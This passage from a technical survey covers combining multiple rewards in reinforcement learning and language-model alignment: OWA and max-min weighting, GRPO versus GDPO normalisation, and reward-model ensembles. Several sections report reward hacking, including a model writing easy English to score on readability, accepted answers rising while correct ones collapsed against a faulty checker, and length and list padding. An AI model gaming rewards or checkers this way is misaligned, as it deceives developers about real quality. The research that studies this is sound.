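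If training starts from A with an OWA that puts a weight of 0.75 on the worse average, the weights are 0.25 for helpfulness and 0.75 for harmlessness, because harmlessness is worse at A. Under these weights B scores 7, C 4, D 3.25 and A 3, so training moves to B. Helpfulness is now worse, so the weights swap and training returns to A.

| Round | Policy | Next weights | Average of all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
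| 1 | A | (0.25, 0.75) | (9, 1) |
| 2 | B | (0.75, 0.25) | (5, 5) |
| 3 | A | (0.25, 0.75) | (6.33, 3.67) |
| 4 | B | (0.75, 0.25) | (5, 5) |

The policies keep changing from round to round, but their average settles and is (5.04, 4.96) after 101 rounds. To obtain (5, 5), the developer has to deploy a mixture of the policies from different rounds. C never appears, because each round maximises a weighted sum.

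Fully swapping the weights works here because the example is symmetric and has no better policy between A and B. Suppose the developer adds a policy scoring (6, 6), which has the highest OWA. Under weights of 0.25 and 0.75 it gets 6 and B gets 7, and after the swap A scores higher than it does. Alternating between the two sets of weights therefore never selects it, and the average stays at (5, 5). But if the weights change a little at a time, the weight on helpfulness eventually passes 0.375, where (6, 6) becomes the best policy. Its two scores are equal, so there is no reason to move the weights further.

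Gradual changes also make it possible to prove convergence. The method is a game in which one player picks the weights to lower the score and the other picks the policy to raise it. A player's regret is how much worse its choices did than the best fixed choice in hindsight. If both players' regret per round shrinks to zero, the average of the policies approaches the optimum, provided the achievable set is convex, as it is with mixing. *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling* (2026) uses this argument for a method that adjusts how often it trains on each task. Its weights have a regret bound because they follow a standard gradual update called mirror descent. A regret bound for the policy is harder to guarantee when the policy is a neural network.

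In *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Park, Byeon and colleagues apply the idea to the worst average return. Let $L(w)$ be the highest weighted sum that any policy can achieve with weights $w$. They prove that $L$ is convex and that its lowest value equals the highest achievable minimum. In the four-policy example, $L$ is the larger of $1 + 8w$ and $9 - 8w$, which reaches its lowest value, 5, at $w = 0.5$.

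These weights alone don't single out (5, 5) on the flat front, so Park and colleagues add an entropy term, as Lu and colleagues did. For White's three actions, worth (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), the best policy takes each of the first two half the time. With an entropy weight of $\alpha$, the algorithm gives each of those two a probability of

$$\frac{1}{2 + e^{-1/(2\alpha)}},$$

which is 0.498 at $\alpha = 0.1$ but only 0.38 at $\alpha = 1$.

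The algorithm alternates between improving its value estimates for the current objective weights and adjusting those weights to reduce $L$. The slope of $L$ with respect to each weight is the policy's average return on that objective, so each adjustment shifts weight from objectives with high returns to those with low returns. To estimate the slope, Park and colleagues copy the value network about 20 times, change the objective weights slightly for each copy, train each copy for one step and fit a straight line to the results.

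On a simulated junction with heavier traffic from the north and south, training with learned weights gave the worst road a return of −1455, compared with −2397 for training on the plain average. The learned weights were 0.43 for north, 0.30 for south, 0.15 for east and 0.12 for west. Fixing the weights at equal values widened the gap between the roads again.

Their other main test is a maze with one item of one type and three of another. A perfect agent would collect all four, so the objectives don't conflict and the test measures how well each method learns. Agents trained with the new algorithm collected an average of 0.96 items of the first type and 2.88 of the second, compared with 0.76 and 2.56 for agents trained on the plain average. A method based on the minimum within each episode did worst, with 0.64 and 0.60. Its learning signal stays at zero until the agent happens to collect both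 types, which is a general risk of training on a minimum.

In *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026) cover many trade-offs with one network that takes the user's preferences as an input. They apply the smooth Chebyshev function to the average returns and use its slopes as the next weights. With equal preferences, an ideal point of (9, 9) and a smoothing parameter of 1, the slopes at A put 98% of the weight on harmlessness. The weights change smoothly between A and (5, 5), where they are equal.

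Each update maximises the resulting weighted sum minus a KL penalty for moving away from the previous policy. Because the penalty is always measured from the most recent policy, it slows the changes without shifting the final optimum, whereas a fixed entropy term would shift it. For problems with finitely many situations and actions, Kubo and colleagues prove that each set of positive preferences has exactly one optimal objective vector, that every Pareto optimal vector is optimal for some preferences, and that the gap to the best score after $k$ updates shrinks at least as fast as $1/k$.

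The proofs don't cover neural networks, but Kubo and colleagues tested a network version on eight tasks with discrete actions. Its average hypervolume rank among six methods was 1.75, compared with 4.25 for linear weighted sums. Its lead on expected utility was within the margin of error, and its solutions were less evenly spaced than those of two other methods.

For language models, Xiong and Singh also break the problem into a series of weighted sums. In each round, the direction from the current averages to the nearest point of their target set supplies the weights. They avoid retraining by first training one policy $\pi_i$ for each reward under the same KL penalty. With weights $\alpha_i$ that add up to 1, the optimum is then

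$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \prod_i \pi_i(y \mid x)^{\alpha_i},$$

because each $\pi_i$ is the reference policy times $\exp(R_i/\beta)$, and multiplying the powers adds up the weighted rewards. The formula is exact for complete responses, but applying it token by token is only an approximation. Xiong and Singh present the method as a cheaper alternative to training on each response's power mean. But their method averages first, so it can accept a mixture of A and B where the per-response version would select C.

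### Normalising rewards within a group

GRPO normalises the reward using the group's mean and standard deviation. With several rewards, the training signal depends on whether the developer normalises each one before adding them up or normalises the total.

Suppose the model writes two responses to a prompt and can earn two rewards of 0 or 1. If one response earns nothing and the other earns one reward, the totals are 0 and 1, and GRPO turns them into advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If the other response earns both rewards, the totals are 0 and 2, but the advantages are the same. Liu and colleagues argue that the second case should produce a stronger signal. Their method, GDPO, normalises each reward separately and then adds up the results:

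$$A_j = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{r_{ij} - \mathrm{mean}_i}{\mathrm{std}_i},$$

where $r_{ij}$ is the score of response $j$ on reward $i$. The advantages are now ±0.71 in the first case and ±1.41 in the second. A final normalisation over the whole batch stops the signal from growing with the number of rewards.

*BalCapRL* (2026) proves that, under GRPO, replacing a response with another that has the same weighted sum never changes the advantage. A developer who maximises a weighted sum has decided that such responses are equally good, so this isn't necessarily a fault. GDPO doesn't always give them different advantages either. Liu and colleagues state that it gives non-zero advantages to three responses that earn (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), but with equal weights the two normalised rewards cancel, so all three advantages are zero.

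GDPO is still linear within each group, with $w_i/\mathrm{std}_i$ as the effective weights. It therefore doesn't help to select C, as the advantages for a group of all four responses illustrate:

| Response | Sum, then normalise (GRPO) | Normalise, then sum (GDPO) | Minimum, then normalise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.78 | 0.23 | −0.71 |
| B | 0.78 | 0.19 | −0.71 |
| C | −1.31 | −0.36 | 1.41 |
| D | −0.26 | −0.06 | 0 |

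Training on the minimum is the only method that makes C more likely. GDPO's effective weights also vary with the responses in the group, so no fixed weighted sum describes what it maximises.

Normalising each reward separately does solve the problem of mismatched scales. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proposed the same step without the batch normalisation. They prove that for large groups and uncorrelated rewards, the correlation between a reward and GRPO's advantage is the reward's standard deviation divided by that of the total. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. After separate normalisation, both are 0.71, and multiplying a reward by a positive constant has no effect.

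They trained models to translate English into readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability reward varied more. In one example, a Llama model trained with GRPO wrote easy English instead of Japanese and got a readability score of 0.99. Across the test set, GRPO raised this model's readability from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. Normalising the rewards separately gave 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for accuracy. A language model judge preferred the translations trained with separate normalisation to the original model's 69% of the time, compared with 36% for GRPO's.

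The disadvantage is that dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies small differences. If 15 of 16 responses earn a reward of 1 and the other earns 0, the failure gets a normalised score of −3.75. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) describes this magnification as useful for rare safety violations. But *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that it makes the training step noisier when rewards barely differ within a group. A reward model that scores all the responses almost equally could therefore contribute mostly noise.

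Liu and colleagues found that GDPO did better than GRPO on most measures. In tool calling, it raised the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 30.2% to 32.8%, and the share of correctly formatted outputs from 76.3% to 80.7%. Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation gave no correctly formatted outputs at all. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens, with these results on AIME, a competition for school students:

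| Training | Accuracy | Responses over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, conditioned length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, conditioned length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Without conditioning, models trained with either GRPO or GDPO learned to write short answers first, and accuracy initially fell. Reducing the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference. The conditioned reward gives credit for a short answer only if it is also correct. If $c$ and $l$ are 1 for a correct and a short answer and 0 otherwise, the total for each response changes from $c + l$ to the non-linear $c(1 + l)$. A short wrong answer, which previously scored the same as a long correct one, now scores 0. Changing the reward improved GDPO's accuracy by 4.6 points, more than the 2.9 points gained by switching from GRPO to GDPO with the original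 reward.

Other comparisons are less favourable to GDPO. Fang and colleagues, whose own method combines gradients instead of rewards, trained a 4-billion-parameter model three times with each algorithm. Average helpfulness was 5.17 with GDPO and 5.11 with GRPO, and harmlessness was 6.44 and 6.41. On mathematics, GDPO's answers were shorter (1,392 tokens against 1,568) but less accurate (59.3% against 60.7%), so it traded accuracy for brevity rather than improving on both. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), none of four GDPO variants beat a single reward that credited secondary goals only when the answer was correct. Two of the four runs crashed or ran out of memory, so they are weak evidence about normalisation itself.

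## Several reward models that estimate the same thing

When several reward models estimate the same quality, such as helpfulness, disagreement between them is a sign of error rather than a trade-off. The problem is to combine the scores so that training doesn't exploit the errors.

### How training exploits errors

Training also favours responses that score highly only because the reward model overrates them. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stage at which raising the reward model's score lowers the true reward.

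Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect with a large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements and then optimised against the smaller ones. The large model's score first rose and then fell. One of their methods was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a model writes $n$ responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. For this method the true score followed

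$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. The score peaks at $d = a/2b$, and at $d = a/b$ the whole gain has disappeared.

Ordinary random error doesn't explain the fall in true quality. If true quality and the errors were independent, normally distributed and equally variable, true quality would keep rising, by half as much as the reward model's score. The errors must therefore have a different distribution, or training must also exploit something more systematic.

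In one experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a model was trained with GRPO against a faulty automatic checker. The share of its answers that the checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

### Five scores for one response

Suppose five reward models score two responses for helpfulness. Response F gets 9, 9, 8, 8 and 1, and response G gets 7, 6, 6, 6 and 5. Four of the models may overrate some feature of F, or the fifth may underrate it, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

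| Rule | F | G | Degree of optimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Second-lowest score | 8 | 6 | 0.25 |
| Mean of the two lowest | 4.5 | 5.5 | 0.125 |
| Minimum | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 2.4 | 5.8 | not fixed |

The last column uses Yager's measure. The second-lowest of five scores is a low quantile, a quarter of the way from the lowest rank to the highest. It favours F because it does not depend on the lowest score, whereas under the minimum one model's low score can rule out a response. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) trains a reward model to predict a distribution of rewards, so low quantiles are available without an ensemble. The Hurwicz criterion suits this problem less well because it gives weight to the highest estimate, which is the most likely to be too high.

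The variance rule isn't an OWA, and it can behave oddly. If one of F's scores rises from 9 to 10, F's result falls from 2.4 to 2.12, because the extra disagreement outweighs the higher mean. With a variance weight of 1 instead of 0.5, F's result is −2.2, which is lower than any model's score.

All these rules except the mean also need the models to share a zero point. As Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?*, each model's scores include an arbitrary constant that can differ between prompts, so the lowest score may come from the model with the lowest constant. They add a small training penalty on the squared sum of the scores for the two responses in each training pair, which pulls the pair's average towards zero. The mean doesn't need a shared zero point because the constants shift it equally for every response to a prompt.

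### An exponential average

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, from June 2026, derives the mean, the minimum and the variance rule from one formula. Let $p$ be the distribution of possible rewards for a response, such as an equal chance of each of the five scores. Imagine an adversary who can replace $p$ with a worse distribution $Q$, but pays for the change with a KL penalty. The response's cautious reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

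$$\tilde r = \min_Q \Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, p)\Big\}.$$

Let $Q^*$ be the distribution proportional to $p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}$. Solving this for $r$ and substituting the result, as in the derivation of the optimum under a KL penalty, turns the expression in brackets into

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, Q^*) - \beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

The first term is zero when $Q = Q^*$ and positive otherwise, so

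$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

If $p$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the adversary's best choice is a Gaussian with the same variance and a mean of $\mu - \sigma^2/\beta$. The penalty for this shift is $\sigma^2/2\beta$, half of what the shift takes off the mean, so

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

This is the variance rule with a weight of $1/2\beta$. For the two responses, the exact and Gaussian formulas give:

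| $\beta$ | F, exact | F, Gaussian | G, exact | G, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.48 | 6.54 | 5.98 | 5.98 |
| 1 | 2.61 | 2.40 | 5.80 | 5.80 |
| 0.5 | 1.80 | −2.20 | 5.63 | 5.60 |

The exact formula approaches the mean as $\beta$ grows and the minimum as $\beta$ shrinks, and F ranks first once $\beta$ is above about 5.5. The Gaussian formula can fall below the minimum. When $\beta$ is below about 0.77, it gives F less than 1, although no distribution over F's five scores has an average below 1.

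The paper still recommends the Gaussian formula for small ensembles, because the exact formula is biased upwards in small samples and sensitive to a single low score. But it also calculates that, with five models, the estimated variance has a relative error of about 71%. F's scores are also far from Gaussian, so the recommendation is least reliable for the kind of response the rule is meant to catch.

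The paper uses the same $\beta$ for the adversary and for the KL penalty in training, though it notes that they could differ. When they are the same, each rule multiplies a response's reference probability by a factor, before renormalisation. For training on one model's score $r_i$, the factor is $e^{r_i/\beta}$. For training on the mean of the five scores, it is the geometric mean of the five models' factors, and for training on the exponential average, it is their harmonic mean.

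Reversing both signs gives an optimistic rule, $\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, which corresponds to the ordinary mean of the factors. In the Gaussian case it adds $\sigma^2/2\beta$ instead of subtracting it, and as $\beta$ shrinks it approaches the highest score. With $\beta = 1$, F gets 8.40 and G gets 6.20. If the reward models are fixed, this rule steers training towards the responses the models are most likely to overrate. It is more useful when the developer can collect new ratings during training, because ratings of responses the models disagree on are the most informative.

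### The first experiments

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested the mean, the minimum and the variance rule in a setup like Gao and colleagues'. They trained five small reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds, and treated a much larger model's scores as the truth. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

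With best-of-$n$ sampling from up to 12,500 responses, ensembles raised the final true score by about 30% compared with single reward models, and by about 75% when labels were noisy. Using the minimum or the variance rule prevented over-optimisation, but taking the mean led to it when labels were noisy. With PPO, these two rules reduced over-optimisation, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it. Stopping it with a single reward model required a penalty of 0.2, which significantly lowered the final score.

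Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and found smaller benefits. They pretrained five language models from scratch and made five reward models from each, so they could compare ensembles with different pretraining to ensembles that differed only in the last stage of training. In best-of-$n$ sampling of summaries, they measured how often the chosen summary beat one from the starting model, as judged by a larger reward model:

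| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
| Mean of five, same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Mean of five, different pretraining | 90.0% |

The choice of rule mattered less than the choice of models. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it. The minimum did worse overall, though it did slightly better than the mean with smaller reward models on this task.

Ensembles did not prevent reward hacking. After training for helpfulness, about half of the assistant's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Models trained for summary quality doubled the length of their summaries, while those trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers. All the reward models in the ensemble gave higher scores for these changes, so the mean and minimum scores rose too.

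### Errors that the models share

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why disagreement misses such cases. Suppose reward model $j$ gives a response its true quality plus a shared error $c$ and an individual error $u_j$, all independent. With $J$ models,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{error of the mean}) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J},$$

while the expected variance of the scores around their mean is

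$$\frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

The shared error doesn't appear in the second formula, and adding models doesn't reduce its contribution to the first. If all five models give a third response a 9 when it deserves a 2, every rule in the table prefers it to G, and the variance rule applies no penalty. The developer can't detect this from the scores alone, because a response that deserved the 9 would get the same scores. Detecting it requires outside evidence, such as human ratings or an exact check of the answer.

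The remaining error does more harm in a wider search. If the mean's errors have no constant bias and tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with variance $v$, the mean overrates the highest-scoring of $K$ responses by at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$ on average. Going from 32 to 1,024 responses raises this limit by about 41%.

A common summary of the dependence is the effective number of models. If the errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, the mean of $J$ models is only as accurate as the mean of

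$$\frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. This never exceeds $1/\rho$, however many models there are. Afrin and Shihab found that four reward models were worth about 1.5. The figures for language models used as judges are similarly low. The nine in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) were worth 2.18, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of items. The ten in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were worth 3.51, and the 21 configurations in *SynthAVE* (2026) about 2.6. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between families, so mixing families helps but leaves much of the problem.

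Afrin and Shihab also compared six ways of combining five reward models, using each method to choose among 32 answers to a mathematics problem. Answers chosen by the mean were correct 10.0% of the time, and those chosen by the minimum or the uncertainty penalty 10.8%, a difference well within the margin of error. The test was very unlikely to detect a small advantage, since it used only 120 problems and the model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time. Using all five reward models did raise the share of correct answers, by 2.8 percentage points over the average for a single reward model.

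### Newer uses of uncertainty

The variance can also control how far the policy moves. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, multiply the KL penalty on each response by the variance of its reward, so the policy stays closer to the reference where the reward models disagree. Using ten reward models, they trained GPT-2 in 80 runs with this penalty and 80 with an ordinary one. The share of runs that ended worse than the reference policy fell from 29% to 5%, while the average true reward was statistically unchanged (0.34 against 0.31). Some of this improvement in reliability may come from a stronger penalty overall, since their theoretical comparison also confines the new policy to a region no larger than the ordinary policy's.

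Their formula for the optimal policy needs a correction. They multiply each reference probability by $\exp(\hat R/\beta\sigma^2)$, where $\hat R$ is the estimated reward, and renormalise. With this factor, adding a constant to every reward would change the policy, although it doesn't change the problem. The factor should be $\exp\big((\hat R - \nu)/\beta\sigma^2 - 1\big)$, with $\nu$ chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1.

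*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) applies the minimum without separate reward models. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a policy directly on comparisons, and the policy's probabilities imply a reward for each response. Barla and colleagues split the comparisons into parts, train one policy on each, and give every response a probability proportional to the lowest probability any policy assigns it, after correcting for the different zero points of the implied rewards. To sample from the result, the developer draws a response from one policy and keeps it with a probability equal to the lowest corrected value divided by that policy's own corrected value.

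For finite sets of prompts and responses, they prove that the method can compete with any policy whose usual responses are well represented in the data. Plain DPO's guarantee requires data on all possible responses. In their experiments, which used a faster token-by-token approximation, a Llama model beat its starting version 76.1% of the time, compared with 70.7% and 69.7% for two other methods designed to prevent over-optimisation. Adding policies to the ensemble doesn't always help, because each one learns from less data. With two 7-billion-parameter models, results got worse when the ensemble had more than two policies. They leave open whether an optimistic version would help a model explore when it can get new feedback.

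An ensemble isn't the only source of an uncertainty estimate. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to predict a single reward model's internal features on typical responses. A large prediction error indicates an unusual response, and they subtract it from the reward. Exploration methods in reinforcement learning add the same kind of error as a bonus. These are the accuracies when the method chooses among 512 answers:

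| Selection by | School mathematics (GSM8K) | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 71.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 81.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty only | 80.3% | 22.1% |

Ignoring the reward and choosing the most typical answer did almost as well on GSM8K and much better on BigBench-Hard, so most of the gain came from avoiding unusual answers. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also uses one reward model, but trains against the worst case among rewards that correlate with it to a chosen degree.

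*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that keeping a model closer to its reference model as a precaution during training on fixed data can increase reward hacking when training later continues on new responses.

### Uncertainty or balance

The minimum is a poor rule if the reward models' errors are independent and equally large for every response. With five models and normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1, the minimum is on average 1.16 below a response's true reward. This doesn't affect the ranking, because the average shift is the same for every response. But the minimum has a variance of 0.45 and the mean only 0.2, so the mean ranks responses more reliably.

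Taking the minimum is useful when the models disagree most about the responses that training would exploit, and at least one of them doesn't overrate those responses. It is more useful if training searches hard enough to find rare errors, or if overrating a bad response does more harm than missing a good one. Adding models makes the rule more cautious. With ten models instead of five, the average reduction grows from 1.16 to 1.54 standard deviations, so the scores of disputed responses fall further.

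A developer who wants balanced scores has a different reason to use the minimum. Policy A's scores of 9 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness may both be correct, and the developer may still not want the high helpfulness score to make up for the low harmlessness score.

With better data, reward models for the same goal become more accurate and their scores converge, so it stops mattering whether we take the mean or the minimum. The choice still matters for A, because its scores of 9 and 1 measure different goals and would not converge with better data.

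A developer may have several goals and several reward models for each one. It is then better to combine the estimates for each goal before combining the goals. Suppose there are five models for each of two goals, and a response gets helpfulness scores of 9, 9, 9, 9 and 2 and harmlessness scores that are all 5. The minimum of all ten scores is 2, which may reflect only one faulty helpfulness model. Taking the mean for each goal first gives 7.6 for helpfulness and 5 for harmlessness, and the minimum of those is 5.

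## What neural-network training finds

The clearest evidence on whether limited networks reintroduce dents, and on whether training reaches the optimum, comes from work outside language models, where researchers can sometimes calculate the true optimum and compare it with the result of training.

### How a narrow network creates a dent

Hu and colleagues studied a network simple enough to analyse completely. It predicts $k$ quantities from the same inputs, with each quantity treated as a task. A shared layer turns each input into $q$ numbers, and each task's output is its own weighted sum of those numbers, with no non-linear step in between. If $q$ is at least $k$, the network can make the best linear prediction for every task at once. If $q$ is smaller, improving one task can make another worse.

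With $q = 1$, the shared layer produces one number per input, and each output can only rescale it. Let $\hat y_i$ be the list of best linear predictions for task $i$ across the training data, and let $s$ be the list of shared numbers, scaled to length 1. The part of task $i$ that the network captures is

$$v_i = (\hat y_i \cdot s)^2.$$

The squared error is a constant minus this score, so higher scores are better.

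The dent comes from squaring the products $\hat y_i \cdot s$. Before squaring, the vectors of these products form an ellipsoid. Squaring removes the signs, which folds the parts of the ellipsoid with different signs over one another. The achievable set is therefore a union of $2^{k-1}$ surfaces, or four for three tasks. Where two of them cross, the front can have a crease that points inwards. A weighted sum can be highest at a point on a smooth surface only if the weights are proportional to the surface's perpendicular direction there. At a crossing, the two surfaces usually have different perpendicular directions, so no weights can be proportional to both.

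Hu and colleagues illustrate this with three tasks whose vectors are roughly (0.98, 0, 0.2), (−0.49, −0.85, 0.2) and (−0.49, 0.85, 0.2). Three surfaces meet at a point that gives every task a score of about 0.22, and they describe this point as balanced, Pareto optimal and unreachable by any weights. It is not Pareto optimal, because setting $s$ to about (0.93, 0, −0.38) scores (0.69, 0.28, 0.28), which is better on all three tasks. But the better point still supports their conclusion, since no single network of this width has a higher worst score and no weights select it. Weights cannot select it because two other networks score (0.96, 0.24, 0.24) and (0, 0.72, 0.72), and mixing them in a ratio of 3 to 1 gives (0.72, 0.36, 0.36), which is higher than the better point on every task.

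For $q = 1$, Hu and colleagues also found that weights reach the whole front exactly when the signs of some of the $\hat y_i$ can be reversed so that no two of them have a negative product. Reversing a sign makes no practical difference, because an output can multiply by −1. When the condition holds, the whole front lies on one surface. The example fails the condition because all three pairs have negative products, and any reversal leaves at least one negative. With two tasks, reversing at most one sign always meets the condition, so weights can miss part of the front only when there are at least three tasks. For $q = k-1$, the condition is similar but applies to the inverse of the matrix of products. They did not analyse the widths in between, and their proof that the condition is necessary makes some technical assumptions about the front when there are more than three tasks.

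If the tasks are independent random draws from a distribution that is symmetric around zero, the condition holds with probability $2^{-O(k^2)}$. A rough count shows why this is so small. There are $k(k-1)/2$ pairs of tasks, but only $2^{k-1}$ patterns of signs that reversals can repair. If each pair's sign were a coin toss, the condition would hold with probability

$$2^{-(k-1)(k-2)/2},$$

which is 1/2 for three tasks, 1/64 for five and about one in 69 billion for ten. Developers rarely combine random tasks, though, and related tasks may have positive products from the start. Checking the condition takes only about $k^2$ steps.

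Hu and colleagues then tested the theory on data from a robot arm. The three tasks, which fail the condition, are to predict the torque at three of the arm's seven joints from the positions, velocities and accelerations of all seven. With $q = 1$, they calculated the exact optimum for each of 100,000 random weightings by decomposing a matrix, without training. The optima clustered at the corners and along parts of the edges of the front, where the network does well on only one or two tasks, and neither local optima nor a shortage of weights can explain why they left much of the centre empty.

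A wide enough network would remove the dent, because a two-layer network with a standard non-linear activation and $nk$ hidden units can fit all $k$ tasks perfectly on $n$ training examples. More capacity would not remove a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, because some prompts have no response that is best on both, but it could let a language model represent more of the mixtures that fill a dent.

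### Combining gradients instead of rewards

Another family of methods keeps the objectives separate and combines their gradients. An objective's gradient is the direction in which to change the network's parameters to raise that objective's score fastest. Jean-Antoine Désidéri's multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), from 2012, looks at every step for the weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible:

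$$\min_{\alpha}\ \Big\| \sum_i \alpha_i g_i \Big\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \alpha_i \ge 0,\ \ \sum_i \alpha_i = 1,$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of objective $i$. As Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) explain in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, the result is a direction that improves all the objectives together, if there is one.

Suppose a network has two parameters, and the gradients are (4, 1) for helpfulness and (−1, 1) for harmlessness. A step along their average, (1.5, 1), would lower harmlessness. MGDA weights the two gradients by 0.2 and 0.8, which produces (0, 1). A small step in that direction raises both scores equally.

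MGDA stops at a Pareto stationary point, where the shortest weighted average of the gradients has length zero. A balanced point in a smooth dent in the Pareto front is one such point. Some weighted sum of the objectives also has zero gradient there, but moving along the front increases that sum, so training on it would drift towards one of the ends. MGDA stays there because no small step improves every objective.

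On the robot-arm data, MGDA and a variant that needs less computation both ended at balanced points in the empty centre. Hu and colleagues also ran each method from 300 random starting points. They report that both consistently found balanced solutions, after discarding every run with a mean squared error above 1 on any task. This left 198 runs of MGDA and 240 of the variant. The data were standardised, so an error above 1 is worse than always predicting the average, and about a third of the MGDA runs failed in this way on at least one task. *GraphAllocBench* also points out that developers have no easy way to specify a particular trade-off with MGDA.

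Choosing at random between two networks fills the dent, as it does for any set of policies. Hu and colleagues drew 100,000 pairs of weightings, found the two optimal networks for each pair, and mixed them in random proportions. The mixtures covered the empty centre and dominated the points that MGDA had found, so those points are Pareto optimal only if the choice is restricted to single narrow networks. However, each prediction from a mixture comes from one network, which may do badly on one or two of the tasks. Averaging the two networks' predictions would be at least as accurate as choosing between them at random, because squared error is convex, but it is equivalent to using a single network with a shared layer twice as wide.

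### Why tuned weighted sums do as well in practice

In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022), Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues found that MGDA and similar methods had no advantage over weighted sums on ordinary multi-task problems, despite their reputation for doing better. They trained models to translate English into two languages at once, and traced a front by varying the share of French examples from 10% to 90%, which has the same effect as varying a weight. They then trained the same models with MGDA and four other specialised methods.

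For French with Chinese and French with German, every method reached the front traced by the weighted sums. In most runs, the specialised methods' weights hardly changed during training, so these methods were in effect weighted sums too. Romanian had only 610,000 training examples, compared with 41 million for French. French with Romanian showed no trade-off on the test data, because a weighting near 0.3 and 0.7 was best for both languages. The specialised methods did not find this weighting because their weights stayed nearly equal.

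Xin and colleagues attribute many of the gains in earlier papers to badly tuned baselines. Researchers often try only three learning rates, and which three they tried changed the results six to seven times as much as the random seed did. The specialised methods also take longer to train. MGDA cut training speed from 11.5 steps per second to 4.8. A model with four times as many layers ran at 5.5 steps per second with a plain weighted sum, and it improved on the smaller model's whole Pareto front.

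Kurin and colleagues found that a plain sum, with no tuning of the weights, matched specialised methods in supervised and reinforcement learning once they added standard single-task techniques such as early stopping. They suggest that the specialised methods help mainly by reducing overfitting, whereas Xin and colleagues think these methods just pick different points on the same Pareto front.

These results are consistent with the theorem about narrow networks. The translation experiments had two tasks, and the condition for full coverage always holds with two tasks, so even the narrow linear network would have no unreachable points. The translation models also had at least 120 million parameters and did not reduce each input to a single number.

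The usual measure of success also favours weighted sums. Xin and colleagues note that papers generally rank methods by some average over tasks, and Kurin and colleagues compare average accuracy on a benchmark of overlapping digits. An average is a weighted sum, so an unsupported point cannot have the highest average. Comparing averages would not show the benefit Hu and colleagues describe, a better result on the worst task.

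However, the translation results don't prove that the fronts had no dents. A specialised method whose weights hardly change would miss a dent for the same reason a weighted sum does, so the two could agree even if a dent existed.

*AutoScale* (2025) accepts both sides of the argument. It treats the computation needed to find good weights as the main open problem, and proposes a way to find them in a single training run. Measuring how often large non-linear networks have non-convex Pareto fronts would settle the dispute. Hu and colleagues are unsure whether their analysis extends to such networks.

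### Too few weights and unreliable values

In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (multi-objective reinforcement learning), Shah and Jeewa (2025) compared three versions of Q-learning, a method that estimates the future reward from each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. One version combines the estimates for each objective with a linear weighted sum, and another uses a Chebyshev function. Both need a new run for each weighting. The third, Pareto Q-learning, keeps a set of estimates that don't dominate one another, so it can learn many trade-offs in one run.

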